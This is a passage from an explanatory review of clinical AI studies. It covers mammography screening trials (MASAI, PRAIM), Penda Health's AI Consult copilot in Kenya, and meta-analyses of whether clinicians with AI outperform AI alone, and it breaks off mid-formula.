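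Finding a cancer doesn't always help the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Detecting them is called overdiagnosis, and treating them only does harm. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the other 1.2 would presumably either have been found at a later screen, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, or never have appeared at all.

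Lund University reports that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The European panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is plausible because invasive cancers are generally more dangerous than those confined to the milk ducts, but harmless cancers also tend to be small. Counting cancers at later screening rounds would help show whether the benefit is real.

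MASAI gives programmes that already use two radiologists good reason to switch to AI-supported reading. AI-supported reading would find more cancers with far less work, and a large increase in interval cancers is unlikely. However, MASAI has not shown that fewer women will later be diagnosed with a cancer that screening missed.

### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on an even larger group of 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In this study, called PRAIM, 119 radiologists read the scans. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the AI.

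Each scan in both PRAIM groups had two readers, and it counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used Vara's software. The software tagged more than half of all scans as "normal" and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read the scan without seeing any marks. If she cleared a scan that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look, and she could change her mind or reject the alert. This safety net is close to the alert-only pattern.

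After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The AI group's rate was 17.6% higher (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

The adjustment is important because nobody assigned the scans at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and they could already see the "normal" tag in their worklist when they chose. Some read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult scans, and because a suspicious scan was easier to discuss if colleagues had all marked it in the same software. This gave the AI group too many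 easy scans and the control group too many cancers, so a simple comparison would have been biased against the AI.

Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while they were collecting data and had to change their analysis plan. They tested several statistical methods on simulated data and chose one that gives most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The effect of the adjustment was considerable:

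| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, the AI group had a clearly higher recall rate, probably because the pairs of radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including replacing the AI with a placebo, which showed almost no effect, as expected. This makes the result credible, but adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers know about. MASAI avoided this problem by using random assignment.

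Overdiagnosis is also a greater concern in PRAIM. Of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues had similarly found that CAD raised detection of this early form but not of invasive cancer. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval cancer results when they published, so they could not say how many of the additional cancers were worth finding.

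### What the alerts and the radiologists each caught

PRAIM is particularly useful for judging human oversight because the software recorded what happened when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. The safety net alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted it on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them.

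About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, which is often enough that a radiologist can reasonably take the alerts seriously. With CAD, radiologists had to dismiss 2,000 false marks for every true one, so they had good reason to ignore the marks.

Disagreements were less productive when radiologists in the AI group referred scans for group discussion that the AI had tagged as normal. They referred 8,032 such scans, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, so nearly 1,900 women had further tests without a cancer diagnosis. In a modelled scenario where nobody read the scans tagged as normal, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15.0% lower.

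The "normal" tag may have affected how carefully radiologists looked at those scans, so this may be a weaker argument for taking them out of the loop than it appears. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. The numbers are small and unadjusted, so the difference may be due to chance or to who chose to use the AI. Automation bias could also explain it, in which case the 20 cancers understate how many an independent reader could find.

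### When AI support lowered sensitivity

An older experiment shows that AI support can also make radiologists miss more cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected mammograms of 758 Swedish women from 2010 to 2013, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the study, read the scans without AI, then read them again at least six weeks later with the AI's score and marks on the screen. Each time, two radiologists read every scan and discussed any that either had flagged.

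| Who read the 758 scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Relative to reading without AI, sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found. They made fewer errors overall because they raised 71 fewer false alarms, but that is little help to a woman whose cancer they missed.

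The unusual mix of scans explains much of this. Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised that the share was large and became quicker to flag scans. Without AI, they would have recalled a third of the healthy women, far too many for a screening programme. The AI's threshold was suited to ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and using the AI moved the radiologists back towards that threshold. In a real programme, radiologists already clear about 98% of healthy women, so there is much less over-flagging to correct and the 7% fall doesn't predict what would happen in practice.

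The direction of the effect is still informative, because radiologists changed their reading from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only 6 times. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. The AI most easily led radiologists to dismiss subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish new mistakes caused by trusting a wrong output from a general shift towards the AI's threshold, which a programme might use to its advantage. They saw their results as consistent with other experiments, including one that gave radiologists deliberately wrong advice.

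PRAIM may have had better results partly because of how its software presented its output. Al-Bazzaz's radiologists saw the AI's assessment before deciding, which could lead them to dismiss a correct suspicion. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after a radiologist had cleared a scan, so it could add a suspicion but not remove one, which only the "normal" tag could do.

### Separating the AI from the radiologist

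MASAI shows how well the whole arrangement performed, but not which part was responsible, because the researchers changed the number of readers, gave the radiologists risk scores and added marks to the scans at the same time. Any of these might have raised detection. Even the sorting could have helped, because radiologists who know that a scan is high-risk may look harder. In the Swedish experiment, the readers found 81% of the cancers in a list where cancer was common, while the original radiologists had found 61% of the same cancers during ordinary screening.

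The trial also had no arm in which the AI read the scans alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists corrected the AI's errors, added their own, or did both.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). The radiologist therefore seems to have added little to detection, but these figures don't measure the radiologist's effect on false alarms.

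MASAI also did not compare one radiologist using AI with one radiologist working alone, which is the relevant comparison for programmes with single reading. AI-STREAM, a Korean study described in the same review, did make that comparison. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI support, and recalls did not change significantly, but the study did not assign women at random. The review calculates an average across the three studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

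Results may also change when a programme uses different software or equipment. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers connected Google's mammography AI to live scans at 12 sites and found that its threshold needed resetting because the scans differed from the earlier test data. A hospital that buys another product, or sets the same one differently, can't assume it will match MASAI's results.

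PRAIM comes closer to separating the two contributions, but it does not yet show whether radiologists were right to reject safety net alerts. They rejected 1,156, slightly more than they accepted. Each rejection either spared a healthy woman further tests or left a cancer undiagnosed. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out which.

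## Does an AI copilot reduce errors in the consultation?

A clinician seeing a patient can make mistakes in taking a history, choosing tests, making a diagnosis or prescribing treatment, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram answers one question about one image. Two large studies of an AI copilot for consultations come from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see almost all of Penda's patients. They treat everything from fevers in infants to high blood pressure, often with no specialist to consult.

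### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe Penda's copilot, AI Consult. The clinician types notes into the patient's electronic record as usual. Whenever she finishes an important field, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The accompanying instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The answer arrives within about three seconds in one of three colours:

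- Green is a tick, meaning the model found no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues.

After an alert, the clinician can change her decision or leave it as it is. She is therefore in the loop, although the software mostly checks her work, as in the alert-only pattern. In an example from Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

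Much of the design work went into deciding when to give advice. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by that point the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. Penda also had to limit the red alerts. In early tests, the software raised one for almost any gap in the patient's history, and clinicians might soon have ignored them all.

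### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The higher total matches OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), which swaps two digits in the size of the AI group. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results.

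To count errors, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the software.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
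|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits without the copilot to 29% with it, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the physicians didn't know which group they were rating, their disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

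A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters with the copilot and 490 without it. If a clinician asked about allergies but didn't record the answer, a physician reading the note could reasonably mark her down. History-taking, where incomplete notes matter most, also improved the most. However, clinicians with AI Consult prescribed the wrong medicine less often, which is harder to explain by longer notes alone.

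OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. It also advised Penda on developing the copilot, which runs on an OpenAI model. Keeping the raters unaware of the groups protects the individual scores from bias, but an independent test was still needed.

### What happened to the red alerts

Clinicians often ignored the red alerts at first. Penda could measure this because it also ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. It counted visits as "left in red" if the software's last assessment of any part of the visit was still red. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference.

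From March, Penda actively promoted the copilot. Colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and managers coached clinicians who rarely acted on alerts. Clinicians also learned how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% in this period, compared with 4.3% in the first month (confidence interval from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction).

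Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also repaired the software during the first month. Clinicians had been getting alerts late, and some red alerts had not appeared reliably. Still, a hospital that installs a similar copilot without coaching its clinicians should probably not expect the results Penda got in March and April.

The physicians' ratings suggest that the alerts were worth reading. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% that ended in yellow and 34% that ended in green. This doesn't prove that following the red alerts would have prevented the errors, since difficult cases may produce both more alerts and more mistakes. A clinician who takes a green tick as approval of her treatment plan may also overlook an error in about one visit in three.

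Two patients died among the cases that staff reported to Penda's safety system. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician was in the AI group. AI Consult gave several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the first month and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician had no access to the copilot. The silent version raised red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs.

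Korom and colleagues considered both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of AI Consult. They found no case among the 12 safety reports in which its advice caused harm. In three cases, AI Consult failed to catch the clinician's error, including a prescription for a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients fared better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 at all 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the copilot but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.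 Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

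Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failure was rare, this means roughly 23% fewer failures among comparable patients. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult made a difference.

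### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. This matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of who sees the patient, the raw comparison makes the group with more patients there look worse.

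An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With copilot | Without copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a fifth lower with the copilot. But the overall failure rate is higher with the copilot, because most patients treated with it attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. Something similar probably happened in the trial, although Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. A few officers with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

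The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for software that comments on notes. Confirming a 23% reduction would take more than 40,000 patients, by a rough calculation from the trial's assumptions. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, said in a story carried by Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

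The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but the results provide little information about rare harms. Seventeen patients without AI Consult and 14 with it went to hospital or died, and the reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the copilot. The paper calls the copilot "safe" in its abstract, but cautions in its discussion section that finding no difference is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe.

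The trial may also have understated how useful AI Consult could be. Clinicians with and without it worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas. The trial began only four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the copilot recently. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the software's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, rather than just what to write down to avoid a red rating, they might have kept some of the benefit after losing access.

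Clinicians often followed only part of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the clinicians had followed some or all of the advice.

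The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, unlike the active rollout. Clinicians in the trial also seem to have engaged with it less, judging by consultation times. In the 2025 study, the median was 16.4 minutes with the copilot and 13.0 without it, and the gap widened as the number of alerts grew. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The trial may therefore be a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches a copilot on.

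### Better decisions, similar outcomes

A process error is a mistake in the care itself, such as prescribing the wrong medicine, while a patient outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards. The 2025 study mainly measured process errors, and the trial measured both. In the trial, a panel of physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it.

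A copilot can reduce process errors without producing a detectable change in outcomes. Suppose AI Consult prevents 12.7% of treatment errors, as in the 2025 study, and that every treatment failure results from such an error. If the errors it prevents are as dangerous, on average, as the rest, failures would also fall by 12.7%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. That is two or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients, whereas the trial was designed to detect a reduction of ten. If errors cause only half the failures, the benefit is half as large. It would be larger if the copilot mainly prevented the most dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do.

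Most process errors also do no harm detectable within 14 days. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or infection, and many such patients recover whatever the clinician prescribes. An unnecessary antibiotic contributes to resistance but rarely sends anyone back to the clinic. Untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke. If Njeri had sent the infant with the heart defect home, the infant might well have counted as a success on day 14.

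Patients' behaviour can make poor care look good. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given medicines the physicians considered inappropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered.

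Another possible explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found little difference in specific decisions. Among patients with a high fever, clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics in 42% of cases with AI Consult and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with AI Consult and 5.5% of those they assessed without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever groups were small. More encouragingly, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, while the language model cost only $0.04.

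*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier studies and found that documentation improved when clinicians worked with language models, but that factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26–36%. The physicians' ratings are reasonable evidence that AI Consult improves decisions, but a clinic should not adopt it expecting patients to recover sooner.

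Few studies have tested how copilots affect patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, before the Kenyan trial appeared. Most measured short-term task performance, and 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning, only four measured clinical outcomes in patients, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis.

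About 86% of the 140 studies had positive results, but these could be on any outcome the researchers had chosen, even whether users liked the software. Only 86 of the studies compared people working with AI to people working without it. Strong and colleagues caution against treating the 86% as an estimate of how well people and AI work together. For example, the Kenyan trial would have counted as another success if Agweyu and colleagues had measured only the quality of the notes.

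### When the copilot suggests the diagnosis

AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written. Other copilots suggest diagnoses while the clinician is still talking to the patient, which could help her ask better questions but could also mislead her. The Kenyan trial provides little evidence about this danger, because the panel rated only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

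In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen family physicians in Madrid each hold 20 spoken consultations with a language model playing patients from a set of 40 deliberately difficult cases. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to take place with or without an AI copilot, which listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. Pinilla works for the company that makes the copilot.

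At the end, physicians listed up to three diagnoses, and three other physicians judged them without knowing whether the copilot had been visible.

| Result | With copilot | Without copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three listed | 105 of 140 (75%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 79 of 140 (56%) | 61 of 120 (51%) |
| Average length of consultation | 364 seconds | 329 seconds |

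After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the copilot raised the share of diagnosis lists that included the correct diagnosis by 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in the first diagnosis listed was not statistically significant. A longer list of plausible diagnoses is useful when a physician is deciding which tests to order, but less so when she must treat the patient at once.

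The benefit over ordinary practice would probably be smaller than the study found, because Cusacovich and colleagues did not let physicians in either group consult guidelines, the internet or colleagues, which they might do with a real patient. The researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians without the copilot got wrong. Some of those physicians were unlucky, and their cases would have looked easier on a second attempt even without AI. This may partly explain why the copilot seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to make results slightly worse with the easiest.

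The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it. In 29 of these (57%), the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. In the other group, the copilot ran unseen and its main suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations. Physicians independently made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%), so the copilot can't be blamed for all 29 matching errors in the first group. Here too, physicians and AI evidently make some of the same errors.

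After adjustment, matching errors were about 17 percentage points more common when physicians saw the wrong suggestion than when they did not. Because there were so few consultations, the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points fewer matching errors to 36.8 points more, so automation bias is a plausible explanation but not an established one. If the true effect is close to 17 points, roughly one wrong suggestion in six leads a physician to rank first a wrong diagnosis she would not otherwise have chosen.

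## Does a clinician with AI do better than AI alone?

The copilot studies from Kenya and Madrid compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not. Neither study had the AI decide cases alone, so they can't show whether clinicians with AI did better than the AI would have. A clinician with AI can make fewer errors than she would alone but more than the AI would. In that case, as in the residual-error model, her review adds more errors than it removes.

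Calling human review a safety measure implies that it makes the AI's output safer, and testing that requires comparing clinicians who use AI with the AI alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) argues that what matters in practice is whether physicians do better with AI than without it, because AI in clinics supports decisions and regulators require human oversight. That comparison is reasonable for a clinic deciding whether to buy the software, but it doesn't measure what the physician's review adds to the AI.

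### A loss on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted the results to standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

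The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
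| Classifying photos of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, hospitals face Bainbridge's irony, because their staff are least able to improve on an AI at the tasks where it is most worth buying.

The average doesn't tell a hospital what to expect from a particular product, because results varied enormously between experiments and the participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. The test is also slightly too hard, because it compares the combination with the better of two measured scores, and which score is higher is partly due to luck.

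The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Experiments that gave this feedback tended to have better results, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses otherwise. Many clinicians, including radiologists who clear scans, work without such feedback.

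The overall pattern is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 preprint by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each step, so errors could remain.

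Medicine seems to follow a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The trial that made this comparison prominent in medicine is now dated because it used a 2023 model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases taken from real patients. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

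Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and its adjusted lead over physicians without it was 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30). That interval is wide partly because the researchers ran the model only three times on each case.

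Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model once at most. The physicians may also have clung to their first impressions. The trial did not test either explanation.

A second trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2025), asked 92 physicians how they would manage the patients in five written cases, a type of decision that often has no single right answer. This time GPT-4 helped, raising scores by 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), which also reports that physicians using it spent about two minutes longer on each case. But *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) notes that physicians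 with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone in this trial either.

### An AI built for collaboration

Better software should help if poor prompting was the problem. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise both. They used the same six cases and scoring scheme as the 2024 diagnostic trial. Of 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering, and 43 answered first and could then revise.

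| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with normal references | 75% |
| Physicians who answered, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements improved on the physicians alone, but neither outperformed the AI alone. The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, apparently a rounded median. Whichever figure is used, the differences between the AI and the physicians using it were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the physicians matched the AI, because the AI's score comes from only 30 answers and the trial was too small to detect differences under about 10 points between the two arrangements.

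Part of the answer-first group's gain may also come from taking a second look at the case. The 75% is the average score of that group's first answers, and there was no comparison group that revised its answers without AI. After the answer-first physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Answering first is supposed to keep the two opinions independent, but physicians in this trial pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and those answers influenced the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint, reports that the instructions told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's view, but it evidently didn't. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3%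 when it had not. A physician may take such a list as confirmation from a second opinion when the AI has mostly repeated her own. Software could avoid this by running the AI on the case before giving it the physician's answer.

### Rejecting advice that was right

When the AI is much better than the clinicians using it, they can do more harm by ignoring its correct advice than by following its wrong advice, which is the risk people usually worry about.

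*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Participants without AI included the correct diagnosis among their three proposed diagnoses in 37.2% of cases. Those with AI gave their own answer first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise, and they scored 57.5%. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

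Much of the 20-point gap comes from suggestions the participants didn't take. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants corrected only 85 of these answers. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so this is weak evidence that participants could resist bad advice.

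The participants with AI also did worse than the other group before they saw any suggestion (25.4% compared with 37.2%). This may be due to chance or differences between the groups, or the participants with AI may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If so, a hospital that has clinicians answer first can't assume that their first answers are as good as their unaided work.

Radiologists have shown the same reluctance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet giving them its output did not improve their average performance. The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. Telling clinicians to trust the AI more might help, but it would also make them more likely to accept its mistakes.

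### Measuring whether errors overlap

A clinician can improve on a more accurate AI only if she is right in some of the cases it gets wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this before adopting a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan for a set of cases without seeing the AI's answers. The hospital would then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and compare both sets of answers with a reference standard agreed in advance.

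Each case falls into one of four groups. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

In 1,000 cases, the clinicians make 95 errors and the model makes 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% of 1,000). Both are wrong in 15, or 2.1 times as many, so they fail on the same patients more often than chance would predict. Overall accuracy doesn't show this overlap, because two models could each make 75 errors, one mostly on cases that clinicians also get wrong and the other mostly on cases they get right.

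The table also shows what a pair needs to do to outperform the AI. Let *a* be the share of the model's 60 lone errors that the clinician accepts, giving up her own right answer. Let *b* be the share of her 80 lone errors that she keeps, although the model is right. Then:

Errors by the pair = 15 + 60*a* + 80*b*

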